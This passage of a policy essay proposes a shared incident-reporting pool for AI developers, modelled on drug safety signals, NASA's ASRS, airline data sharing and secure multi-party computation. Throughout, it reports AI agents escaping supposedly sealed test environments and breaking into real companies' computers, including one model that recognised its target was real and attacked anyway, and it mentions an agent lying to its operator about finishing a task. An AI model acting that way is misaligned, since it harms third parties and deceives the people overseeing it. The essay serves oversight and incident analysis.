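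Masking would be a serious problem in an AI pool because it would have so few developers. If one company's chatbot has most of the users, its failures will make up most of the comparison group, and a smaller developer with the same failure will look normal.

### From a signal to a cause

A signal is only a hypothesis for other methods to test, as *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines* explains. For example, an arthritis drug will get reports of joint pain even if it doesn't cause any, because its users have arthritis.

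Reading the reports removes many false leads. Of 79 reports of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, reviewers had confirmed four and were still examining another four when Shay and colleagues published. Of 88 reported deaths, only three, all among the clotting cases, appeared connected to the vaccine after a preliminary review.

Eight months after the pause, the FDA concluded that the vaccine caused the clots. Farizo and colleagues list the reasons. The illness was distinctive, it began within a narrow period after vaccination, and there was a plausible biological mechanism. AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses a similar type of modified virus, had also caused it, while the mRNA vaccines, which do not use one, had shown no association. This last reason is close to the pattern that analysts of pooled AI incident data would look for, in which two manufacturers'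 products share a rare failure and a similar component, and products without the component do not have the failure.

### Adapting the methods to AI

An AI custodian that copied the drug regulators' table, with developers in place of drugs, would miss failures that are equally common at every developer, which are the ones it most needs to find. Suppose six developers each file 110 reports, of which ten concern unexpected internet access. Internet access makes up the same share of reports at every developer, so every developer's ratio is 1. The custodian could instead sort the same 660 reports by the supplier of the test environment. If one supplier's environments account for 110 of the reports, and for 54 of the 60 about internet access, that supplier's ratio is 45. The custodian would therefore have to sort the reports by every supplier, tool and component that developers might share.

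Sorting by model would often fail too. Each of Anthropic's four incidents in Irregular's tests involved a different model. A drug's formula may stay the same for decades, but a developer can replace a model or change its safeguards within months, which scatters the reports just as separate national databases do. Even with good health records, it took two years of data to detect the risk from Vioxx. A signal that slow would often concern a model no longer in use, though it might still be useful if the fault lay in a component carried over to newer models.

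Small numbers would also make the statistics unreliable. Suppose a new pool has 100 records, and three of the ten that involve a certain tool describe missing logs, compared with five of the other 90. The proportional reporting ratio is 5.4 and meets all the usual conditions for a signal. The information component does not, because its lower bound is below zero, at about −0.6. Neither result is wrong, since the two measures apply different degrees of caution, but a custodian would be mistaken to treat either threshold as decisive. With so few records, an analyst could read all of them instead.

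The statistics would be more useful for harms to ordinary users, because there could be thousands of reports. A custodian could test whether one kind of dangerous advice makes up an unusually large share of complaints about products built on one model. It would have to watch for stimulated reporting, because a widely publicised lawsuit could easily produce hundreds of complaints about old conversations.

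For rare and serious incidents, the Johnson & Johnson case is a better guide than the formulas. A handful of reports was enough because they were all strange in the same way and experts read them promptly. VigiBase's duplicate-detection software could help find such similarities, since it would give a high score to two records that both mention an obscure web domain, as records of the Irregular break-ins might have. Such a pair probably describes either one incident reported twice or two incidents with a common cause, and a custodian would want to know about both.

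Common failures need a different approach, for the same reason that Vioxx did. If agents ignore instructions every day, an engineer is unlikely to report another case, even if a new supplier's tool has doubled the rate. Developers' logs record these events whether or not anybody finds them suspicious, so searching the logs would reveal increases that reports miss, as searching health records does in medicine. A developer also has the advantage that it can often search its entire record. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts shows that this is practical at one company, though comparing companies would also require denominators.

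Investigators of AI incidents have another advantage over drug regulators because they can rerun a model with one thing changed, as Anthropic did after the break-ins. Drug regulators cannot go back and check whether a patient would have had a heart attack without the drug. A custodian could ask several developers to run the same test with and without a suspected component. This would work only if the developers had kept the old models and a copy of the test environment, so a custodian should ask them to preserve both as soon as it has a signal.

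## How aviation obtains candid reports

Pilots who report flying at the wrong altitude are admitting a mistake that could lose them their licence, whereas a doctor who reports a side effect is usually describing another company's product. Engineers at AI developers are often closer to the pilot's position, because the incidents they know best are ones that they or their employers caused. US aviation has worked for fifty years to make such admissions safe, and it now receives thousands of them a month. It has been worse at acting on them, and the clearest example is a collision near Washington in January 2025.

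Fear of punishment is only one reason pilots don't report incidents. In research cited by Jennifer Homendy (2026) in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, pilots also said that filing a report took effort and that they doubted it would change anything. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates US aviation accidents. AI developers have all these reasons not to report, and they also worry about lawsuits and losing customers.

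### The near miss that TWA never heard about

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain, killing everyone on board. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that investigators then learned another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

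NASA's *ASRS History and Background* (2016) identifies the other airline as United and adds that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also learned of the near miss at the time. If so, the warning reached the agency that regulates all US airlines but still did not reach TWA.

The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 but soon decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which had expertise in aviation research but no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976. NASA ran it, while the FAA funded it and gave immunity to people who filed reports.

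### From a form to an alert

Anyone in aviation can file a report, including mechanics and flight attendants. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. The reporter fills in a form, on paper or online. A strip at the top holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts screen the report within five working days. They are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record.
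3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify what happened.
4. NASA removes the identifying details and returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy.
5. The analysts code the most useful reports in a standard way and add them to a public database. NASA destroys the originals.

If a report reveals a hazard, NASA can alert whoever is able to fix it, without revealing who reported it. NASA cannot order a fix. In 2023, for example, it warned the FAA that two charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. The FAA arranged a correction.

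The phone call is valuable because reporters don't always know which details matter. But NASA can call only while it still has the identification strip, so de-identifying a report rules out later questions. Anthropic, for example, first found three incidents in its tests with Irregular and discovered a fourth some weeks later. If a custodian had already erased the source of the first report, it would not have known whom to ask for a correction.

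ASRS received about 400 reports a month in its early days, and NASA says the system now generally receives more than 10,000. In February 2026 it received 8,846, just over half of them from airline and air taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Since 1976 it has issued about one alert for every 280 reports, so people must read many reports that lead to no alert. NASA credits the system with contributing to several important safety rules, but says nobody can know how many accidents it has prevented.

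### What the immunity covers

The FAA treats a report to NASA as evidence of a constructive attitude. According to FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency may still find that the reporter broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the reporter's licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
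- The FAA has not found, in an earlier enforcement action, that the person committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

A separate rule stops the FAA from using the report, or anything it learns from the report, to punish anyone. This protection also has exceptions for crimes and accidents. NASA forwards reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporter's name still attached. Air traffic controllers have their own scheme.

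The two protections together give a pilot a selfish reason to report. Suppose a pilot strays from an assigned altitude, the penalty would be a 60-day suspension, and there is a 10% chance that the FAA will find out from radar. (These figures are invented.) A pilot who stays silent faces an average of six days' suspension, while one who confesses to the FAA could be suspended for all 60. A pilot who reports to NASA faces no suspension, because the FAA can't learn of the error from the report, and if it finds out some other way, it waives the suspension.

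Immunity is only one reason people file reports. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, said in 2018 that about 42% of reports had nothing to do with breaking a rule. The people who filed those had no penalty to avoid and presumably wanted somebody to fix a problem.

### A pool of airlines' data

ASRS relies on reports from individuals. In 2007 the FAA and the industry started a second pool, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), to which airlines contribute data as companies. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, helped to launch ASIAS and has analysed its data from the start.

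Airlines contribute two main kinds of data to ASIAS. Flight recorders log how each aircraft flew, including any collision warnings. Crews also file voluntary reports with their own airline, and a committee of managers, union representatives and FAA staff reviews them. If the committee accepts a report, nobody may use it to discipline the crew. The committee must reject reports of gross negligence, crime, substance abuse or intentional falsification. ASIAS also includes radar data and controllers' reports. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) puts the total at hundreds of thousands of reports, recorder data from more than 32 million flights and radar data from more than 120 million.

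Crew reports and flight recorder data complement each other. A crew can explain in a report what confused them, and recorder data can show how many other crews did the same thing without reporting it.

ASIAS forbids any punitive use of the data. ASIAS's *About* explains that each contributor owns what it submits and no other contributor can access it directly. MITRE receives the data, removes identifying details and combines the contributors' records. An airline can compare its own record with the average and ask for further analysis of the combined data. Even the NTSB may ask only about specific airline accidents, needs approval from ASIAS's executive board for each request, and cannot publish what it receives without the board's review.

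When MITRE's analysts find a possible hazard, joint teams from government and industry study it and develop voluntary measures. Participation in ASIAS has grown from 42 organisations in 2012 to more than 250 in 2024. Participants now include 45 commercial airlines, 161 private and charter operators, 17 helicopter operators, 16 flight training organisations and four manufacturers.

ASIAS identified one hazard on the approaches to Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, where airliners' collision-avoidance systems were ordering pilots to climb or descend near two sets of bridges over the Potomac River. Pooling airlines' data would have made this much easier to see. Between 2021 and 2024, airlines' recorders logged 78 such orders near the airport that were triggered by helicopters. An airline with a fifth of the flights could have expected about four a year, spread over several locations.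 It might have noticed a problem, but it would have struggled to show that the problem was specific to those places rather than to its own crews.

### The data before the Washington collision

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a PSA Airlines jet collided beside the same airport, killing all 67 people on board. The jet was about to land on runway 33. The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river. A helicopter flying over the east bank at the route's maximum altitude, 200 feet, would pass about 75 feet below an airplane on a normal approach to that runway.

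There was plenty of evidence of the danger. The NTSB found these records of close encounters between helicopters and airplanes near the airport:

| Source | Period | Encounters | Who had access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | February 2020 – October 2024 | 85 | Airlines and ASIAS |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 – August 2023 | 26 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
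| Controllers' mandatory reports | March 2013 – March 2024 | 90 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Reports to ASRS | 1988–2024 | 33 | Public |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 – February 2025 | 0 | Army |
| Radar: within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 – December 2024 | 15,214 | FAA's air traffic arm and ASIAS |
| Radar: within 500 feet, for helicopters on Route 4 or nearby Route 1 | January 2018 – February 2025 | 348 | FAA's air traffic arm |

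Some of these encounters appear in more than one row. The larger radar figure also overstates the danger, because it includes encounters in which a pilot could see the other aircraft and was properly keeping clear of it. Even so, 348 encounters within 500 feet are alarming. Some of the written reports described events close to the eventual accident. One pilot landing on runway 33 reported that a helicopter pilot had confirmed seeing the airplane and then appeared to turn into its path.

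The table also shows how much voluntary reports miss. Pilots' reports to their airlines described about 18 close calls a year, while radar recorded about 390 encounters a month by the looser definition.

The Army's count of zero is the most misleading number. Military flights, including the Army's, made up 79% of helicopter traffic on the routes near the airport, and about half of all helicopter flights on the relevant part of Route 4 exceeded the altitude limit at some point. The Army did not monitor its helicopters' flight data, so it did not know that helicopters routinely flew too high there. Its pilots did not report close calls either. Homendy says the brigade's pilots filed no hazard reports of any kind in the year before the accident. Yet investigators found that the pilots felt comfortable raising concerns with their superiors, so removing the fear of punishment is evidently not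 enough to get pilots to file reports.

### Why the evidence did not prevent the collision

Nobody combined the evidence to determine whether airplanes and helicopters were coming too close together at this airport. That would have required defining "too close", mapping the encounters, and checking the hotspots against written reports from pilots and controllers. The FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter, and it mainly used one of its radar systems to study efficiency. ASIAS had access to data from another system but did not actively monitor them for close encounters.

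That other system was designed to flag risky encounters automatically, and it flagged 874 near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near collision. Homendy says the reviewers largely checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and did not normally look for voluntary reports about the same events. Checking for broken rules was a poor test, because two aircraft can both follow the rules and still nearly collide.

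Comparisons with other airports would have been falsely reassuring. Between 2020 and 2025, collision-avoidance systems near Washington ordered pilots to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with a national average of 21.7. But the systems do not issue these orders to an airplane descending below 900 feet, where there would be too many false alarms, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The systems still gave milder warnings at that height, but about half of the airliners using the airport did not record them for the pool. ASIAS could therefore miss trouble beside the runway that it would have detected near the bridges.

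The people who could have reduced the risk also lacked information. PSA belonged to ASIAS and reviewed its data every month, but the data arrived three to six months late and did not include the FAA's most useful radar measurements. The Army was not a member of ASIAS. Helicopter operators were mostly unaware that their aircraft were setting off alarms in airliners, and one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

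The numbers took work to establish even after the accident, when people knew what to look for. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the board that initial and later estimates had conflicted and that the NTSB had formed a special group to sort out the data.

Some people had identified the danger before the collision, so better analysis alone might not have prevented it. After a helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in 2013 in almost the same place, controllers at the airport proposed moving or eliminating that part of Route 4, and they raised the proposal again in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark collision hotspots on the helicopter chart, but it refused because hotspots were for movements on the ground. Members of the group recalled that senior managers did not explain why they left the route where it was.

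The failure to prevent this collision is harder to excuse than the failure to spot Archegos in derivatives data, because controllers had named the location years in advance. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the FAA's failure to review the available data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. It lists the lack of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor. More data would have helped the Army and the airlines, but the FAA already had enough to justify moving the helicopter route.

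The FAA's culture made this harder to fix. A reporting scheme can protect people who file reports without protecting those who push for action on them. Controllers at the airport were comfortable filing voluntary reports and filed about 40 a year, but some FAA staff feared retaliation if they pressed safety concerns. One safety specialist would not speak to investigators until after retiring, and then described being harassed for opposing unsafe practices.

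The NTSB has asked the FAA to define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of them, and promptly notify everyone involved in one.

### Pilots and AI developers

ASRS works partly because the FAA controls the punishment that pilots fear most. A regulator could promise not to fine an AI developer for anything it reported, but that would not stop an injured user from suing or a competitor from studying the report. The developer's lawyers would probably review each report before it was sent and remove guesses about the cause, which are often what an analyst most needs.

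The immunity conditions would also need rewriting for companies:

- **Inadvertence.** When an AI agent breaks into a real company's computers, the developer may have had no such intention, while the agent pursued the break-in step by step. The rule would have to say that the developer's intentions are what count. It would also have to settle whether switching off a safeguard for a test makes the result deliberate.
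- **A clean record.** A pilot can reasonably hope to go five years without a violation. A developer running millions of agents probably can't, so one finding against it could end its protection just when its reports would be most useful.
- **The deadline.** Anthropic found a January break-in in August. A limit of ten days from discovery could accommodate that. The words "should have known" are worth keeping, because otherwise a developer could stay protected by never searching its logs.
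- **Accidents.** If the rule excluded every event that caused harm, it would exclude many of the incidents an AI pool needs. It would still cover near misses, which developers have the least reason to report at present.

ASIAS is a better model for contributions by companies. Airlines also have legal risks to consider, but they share data because MITRE keeps it from competitors and the FAA has agreed not to use it for punishment. However, airlines rarely compete on safety secrets. Two airlines that fly the same type of Boeing into the same airport lose little if each learns where the other's pilots get confused, and a crash at either frightens the passengers of both. AI developers have more to lose, because their transcripts can reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company trained it. There are also far fewer AI developers than airlines, which makes it harder to hide who contributed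 a record.

### Reports from engineers and testers

An AI version of ASRS would suit individual employees better than it would suit their employers. In the invented example, developer A's engineer corrects a mistyped setting and closes the ticket. The company has little reason to tell anyone, but the engineer might spend ten minutes on a confidential form. An analyst could phone to ask who supplied the test environment and whether it had changed recently. If engineers at B and C also filed reports and took the analyst's call, the analyst would have the supplier's name three times within nine days.

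Unlike pilots, AI engineers have no licence to lose, but their employer can dismiss them or sue them for revealing secrets, so protection for those who report would have to restrain the employer. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposes such protection, in the form of a voluntary US reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS, with legal safeguards for employees against retaliation. An airline's reporting committee is another useful precedent because it includes the union and prevents management from using accepted reports for discipline, though few AI engineers have a union that could take that role.

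Outside testers may be even better placed to notice a common cause, since one tester can see several developers' models fail in the same environment. They also have more to lose by reporting, because the developers are their customers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends safe harbours for outside evaluators, but protection from lawsuits would not stop a developer from hiring somebody else next time.

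People can report only what they notice, and no developer is known to have noticed the break-ins in Irregular's tests before July 2026. An AI pool would also need an equivalent of flight-recorder data, such as automatic counts of how often agents in supposedly sealed tests reach the internet. It would have to check what those counts leave out, because a developer that doesn't log network traffic would report zero escapes, just as the Army reported zero near misses.

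The custodian should also tell suppliers promptly when their products appear in incident reports. A supplier can fix a fault for every developer at once, but it may not discover the fault itself. Irregular learned of its fault from a customer, much as helicopter operators learned from others that they had been setting off alarms.

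## Confidentiality when there are only a few contributors

NASA can publish a pilot's report without revealing who wrote it, because thousands of pilots could have written it. Only about six companies train frontier AI models, so a reader can often guess which one an anonymous record came from. A pool of their records therefore needs more protection than removing names provides.

### Four promises with one name

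People use the word "confidentiality" for at least four different promises:

| Promise | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the source | Readers see the record but not who submitted it | NASA publishes pilots' reports without names |
| Hiding the content | The custodian learns a total, but not the figures behind it | Banks could add up their holdings of a bond without revealing them to anyone |
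| Limiting use | The recipient sees the record but may not use it for certain purposes | The FAA may not punish pilots on the basis of most reports to NASA |
| Limiting onward disclosure | The recipient may not pass the record on | Only contributors can see the nuclear industry's common-cause data |

A developer that fears a lawsuit mainly needs limits on how its data can be used, because the plaintiff already knows whom to sue. A developer that fears revealing how it trains its models needs to keep the content from competitors. Removing its name would hardly help, since a rival can copy a training method without knowing whose it is. Hiding the source mainly protects a developer's reputation, and it is the hardest of these three safeguards to provide with so few contributors.

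### Why removing names is not enough

Each yes-or-no detail that splits the candidates evenly halves their number, so three such details are enough to single out one developer among six. Singling out one of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026 would take about 13. An unusual detail, such as a model's size, its release date or a product that only one company sells, can be enough by itself. Contributors can guess the source more easily than outsiders, because each can start by ruling itself out.

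For example, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had disclosed break-ins during Irregular's tests by August 5, 2026. If a custodian had then published a fourth developer's record without the name, readers would have looked for another client of Irregular and found Google listed on its website. They would probably have identified Google as the fourth developer six weeks before Google confirmed it.

The custodian's own analysts need the full records, including names. Making the records vaguer, for example by giving the quarter instead of the date and leaving out the supplier, would also erase the pattern, because only the supplier and the nine-day window connect the three invented tickets.

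Vagueness is more suitable for what the custodian publishes. Statistical offices often release a figure only if it covers at least three firms. With six developers, though, that rule would block any figure about a fault that had so far affected only two, when a public warning could do the most good.

### Sending the question to the data

The FDA's Sentinel network searches the health records of millions of Americans without collecting them in one place. It works through what engineers call a distributed query:

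1. Insurers and health systems keep their records on their own computers, in a shared format.
2. The FDA chooses a question, and a coordinating centre writes a program to answer it.
3. Each organisation runs the program on its own data and checks the output.
4. The organisations return the results, usually as counts or other summaries, and the centre combines them.

An AI custodian could similarly ask every developer to count the test runs in which an agent reached the internet from a supposedly sealed network, broken down by month and supplier. Each developer would reply with a small table and keep its transcripts.

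The custodian would still learn each developer's counts, and it would have to trust that the program had searched everything. Anthropic's first search for break-ins missed a whole set of tests, and a custodian's program run on the same transcripts would have missed them too. A distributed query is a good way to check a suspicion, but it would not reveal that a mistyped setting, a missing log and a stolen password are connected unless an analyst already suspected the supplier.

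### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Secret sharing can hide each developer's figure even from the custodian. Suppose developers A, B and C had 3, 5 and 4 incidents involving one supplier, and want to know only the total. They do all the arithmetic modulo 100, which here means keeping only the last two digits.

A splits its count of 3 into three shares. It picks 41 and 27 at random and then chooses 35, because 41 + 27 + 35 = 103, which becomes 3. It keeps the first share and sends the second to B and the third to C. B and C split their counts in the same way.

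| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C | Total modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of A's count | 41 | 27 | 35 | 3 |
| Shares of B's count | 62 | 90 | 53 | 5 |
| Shares of C's count | 18 | 44 | 42 | 4 |
| Column total modulo 100 | 21 | 61 | 30 | 12 |

Each developer adds up the column it holds and announces the result. The totals are 21, 61 and 30, which add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100. B has seen only the number 27 from A, and A would have been just as likely to send 27 if it had had no incidents or fifty. The modulus has to be larger than any possible total, because a true total of 112 incidents would also appear as 12.

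*Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* (Abbe, Khandani and Lo, 2011) proposed a version of this for banks. Each pair of banks exchanges random numbers. Each bank then adds the numbers it received to its own figure, subtracts the ones it sent and publishes the result. The random numbers cancel out when the published figures are added up. The five banks in the earlier example could have used this method to learn that they together held $800 million of the same bonds, without any bank revealing its own holding.

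Abbe and colleagues illustrated the method using the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010. These figures were already public, so the illustration did not test whether banks would take part. They also proved that a bank learns only the total and what it can deduce from the total and its own figure. The proof assumes that every bank follows the procedure and none collude.

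In a small group, contributors can use their own counts and the pooled total to learn about each other's incidents. Suppose developers A, B and C had 12 incidents in total, three of them at A. A can subtract its own count to learn that B and C had nine between them. If B and C share their counts with each other, they can work out that A had three. Among six developers, five would have to collude to expose the sixth, but they could also do so by accident. If five publish their own counts, anyone who knows the total can calculate the sixth.

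Computing power is not much of an obstacle. Cordova Niewold (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Collaborative Vulnerability Assessment using Secure Multi-Party Computation*, tested a related method on made-up security data. The calculations took less than 0.11 seconds with up to ten simulated organisations and about six seconds with 50. One output was a group alert. AI developers could use such an alert to learn only whether at least three of them had seen a certain failure, which would reveal less than the exact number.

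### Adding noise to the answer

Differential privacy adds random noise to a published figure to limit what anyone can deduce from it. The parameter ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If one firm changed its answer, the probability of any given published result could change by at most a factor of e^ε, which is about 2.7 when ε = 1. A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more noise.

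Suppose the custodian counts how many of six developers answered yes to a question. One developer can change the count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 1.4 at ε = 1. That error is negligible in a count of 10,000 patients but large when the count cannot exceed six.

In the earlier example of six developers, four or more failed together in about 1% of quarters, nearly always because of a common cause. With the noise, the rounded count would be four or more in about 3% of quarters, and roughly three-quarters of those would be false alarms. The custodian would also miss about 30% of the quarters in which exactly four developers had failed.

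The more questions the custodian answers, the more noise each answer needs. If the custodian answered the same question a hundred times with fresh noise, anyone could average the answers and get close to the true count, so differential privacy limits the total ε across all questions. By the simplest accounting, a custodian that tracked 200 kinds of failure with a total ε of 1 would have an ε of 0.005 for each. The noise in each count would then have a standard deviation of about 283.

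Differential privacy is close to useless for counting developers. It would work much better for statistics about users, such as how many conversations in a month contained a certain kind of dangerous advice.

### What happened when firms pooled their losses

MIT researchers have tried secure computation on companies' real losses from cyberattacks. *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020) introduced their platform, which performs calculations on encrypted data and can unlock the answer only if every contributor supplies its secret key. In Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*, the researchers explain that they wanted to avoid relying on a trusted third party because intruders could break into its systems.

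| Contributors | Data | Some of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Six or seven large companies, 2020 | 50 security incidents | Three kinds of security failure had each cost more than $1 million in total |
| Work on US municipalities, with 84 responses by 2022 | Security measures and losses | An average municipality could expect 0.016 incidents a year, costing about $158,000 each |
| 25 firms in one industry | Incidents from January 2021 to June 2023 that cost more than $5,000 | Four incidents at three firms, which cost $580,000 in total |

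The municipal figures come from Weitzner's 2024 lecture slides, *Why Cyber Risk Measurement and Modeling Matters*. MIT News reports seven companies in the first trial (*Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*), but *Mind the Gap*, a later paper from the same group by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, reports six.

In the first trial, every company said that it blocked unauthorised ports, the channels through which a computer accepts connections, yet attacks through such ports were among the most costly. One company might have blamed its own mistake, but the combined data suggested, as no single company's data could, that a defence they all claimed to have was often failing. An AI pool could usefully run the same check on safeguards that every developer says it has.

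The method made mistakes hard to correct. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the platform as a fairly simple prototype that could only count and add, with staff entering data by hand on computers with no network connection. One firm formatted its data wrongly, which harmed the analysis. The platform used for the 25 firms checked each file before accepting it, but Reynolds and colleagues say the researchers could not clean the data in the usual way because they could not see individual records.

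The encryption worked in the trial with 25 firms, but the results still revealed a lot about individual firms' losses. They showed that two firms had each lost between $50,000 and $500,000, and a third between $5,000 and $50,000. If these bands describe each firm's total losses, one firm must have lost at least $265,000. If one of the two firms in the higher band had lost $100,000, it could then deduce that the other had lost between $430,000 and $475,000.

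Reynolds and colleagues did some similar subtraction to estimate the largest loss for their risk model, and settled on $450,000. In 2024, Magrefty's *Advancing SCRAM* showed more generally that the platform's results could expose sensitive information about individual contributors, and that existing privacy methods were inadequate for such small datasets. Magrefty proposed two alternatives. The first turns each number into yes-or-no questions that firms sometimes answer at random, and the second groups similar values and publishes only a summary of each group. Both hide individual firms by making the data less exact, which is a bigger problem for a pool of six developers than for a group of 25 firms.

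MIT's researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, which would have made each one harder to identify. There are too few AI developers to do the same, although a pool could add the firms that test their models or build products on them.

### Records that nobody can add up

Most of the evidence about an AI incident is text. For example, someone has to read the transcript to learn that Claude Opus 4.7 acknowledged that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. Abbe and colleagues note that cryptographers can in theory compute any function on secret data, but that complicated functions may require too much computing to be practical. Analyzing millions of transcripts this way is far more complicated than adding up loans.

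Finding exact matches is easier. A technique called private set intersection lets two firms learn which entries their lists share and nothing else about each other's lists. If developers had compared the web domains that their supposedly sealed tests had contacted, the domain in Irregular's exercise would have matched. But a developer that could make such a list would already have found its own problem. The comparison would have added only that other developers had the same problem, and perhaps that they should all contact Irregular.

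Firms can also submit false figures when their inputs are secret. Abbe and colleagues accept this, but argue that firms have little reason to lie if nobody can see their figures. That is plausible for a bank that wants to hide a weak position from its rivals. It is less convincing for an AI developer that expects a high industry total to bring stricter regulation, because it could lower the total by understating its own count without being identified.

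Honest errors are just as hard to spot. The Army's count of zero close calls near Washington looks suspicious beside the radar data, but a secret sum would have revealed only the total, not the Army's count. Abbe and colleagues suggest random inspections and penalties for misreporting, but these would require someone to see the underlying records.

These techniques would therefore be most useful for narrow questions, such as how many agent runs the developers performed in total in a month or how many developers use a certain supplier. An analyst has to read the records to investigate a signal, and developers will want legal protection before they allow that.

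### Legal protection for submitted records

Weitzner quotes an earlier finding about companies that run critical infrastructure: without assurances of confidentiality, "candid participation by the private sector will not occur". The law can offer several such assurances.

One protection is an exemption from public-records requests. Under the US Freedom of Information Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, but the agency may withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that this covers information a firm normally keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. Developers' transcripts would often qualify, but a requester can challenge the agency's decision in court. A statute that exempted the pool's records by name would give developers more certainty.

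The law could also limit what plaintiffs can obtain and use in court. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 is a good model. A US hospital can analyse its own errors and send the analysis to a registered patient safety organisation, which compares it with analyses from other hospitals. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain that analysis or use it as evidence. They can still obtain the patient's medical records, so the hospital cannot hide evidence by submitting it to the organisation. An equivalent law for AI would protect an engineer's candid account of why an agent crossed a limit, while leaving the original logs available to anyone the agent had harmed. The rules on banks' confidential supervisory information make a similar distinction.

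The closest existing law for technology companies is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. It protects companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a security flaw or an attacker's methods, with each other or the government. It exempts what they share from public-records requests and preserves trade secrets and legal privilege. Agencies may not use the information to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities.

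The Act would cover only some of the data in an AI incident pool. If an agent broke into a website, details of the flaw it exploited would probably count as a cyber threat indicator. A record of an agent lying to its operator about finishing a task probably would not, and neither would most evaluation data. The Act also protects only the sharing of data, so the website's owner could still sue the developer over the break-in.

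The Act may not be in force for much longer either. It lapsed during the 2025 government shutdown, and *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reported in late November that it was due to expire again on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding bill has kept it in force this autumn, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026).

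Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections in the cyber threat-sharing law through 2035, and they hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). But a standoff over renewal has lasted more than a year (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*).

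The Act still protects information that companies shared before a lapse, but industry groups and federal officials warn that a lapse could discourage any further sharing. Even a short gap would hurt a pool of six developers, so a law protecting the pool should have no expiry date, or at least a distant one.

### If somebody steals the pool

Legal protection does not deter a foreign intelligence service, and a pool of weaknesses that developers have not yet fixed would be an excellent target. Someone who broke into the pool might learn which attack works on all the developers' safeguards, rather than learning about only one company's.

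Intruders have breached similar collections of confidential reports. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that an intruder had read confidential reports of security flaws and had apparently used one to attack Firefox users. In January 2024, hackers broke into a system run by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which chemical plants had filed assessments of their own vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but warned the plants that the hackers might have seen it. If CISA cannot reliably keep intruders out, the custodian of pooled AI incident data should plan for a breach.

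The custodian can limit the damage by collecting less. It needs only the supplier's name, the dates and a short description of each event to notice that several developers have had trouble with the same supplier. The exact steps by which an agent got past a safeguard can stay with the developer until an analyst has a reason to ask for them, and the analyst can then read them on the developer's own computers.

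Deleting old records would also reduce the risk, but some patterns take a long time to emerge. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and a custodian that erased everything after six months would have had nothing from January to compare it with. It would be better to delete the technical details once every affected developer has fixed the weakness, and to keep the supplier, the dates and the type of failure for years.

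## What AI developers must report or agree to share now

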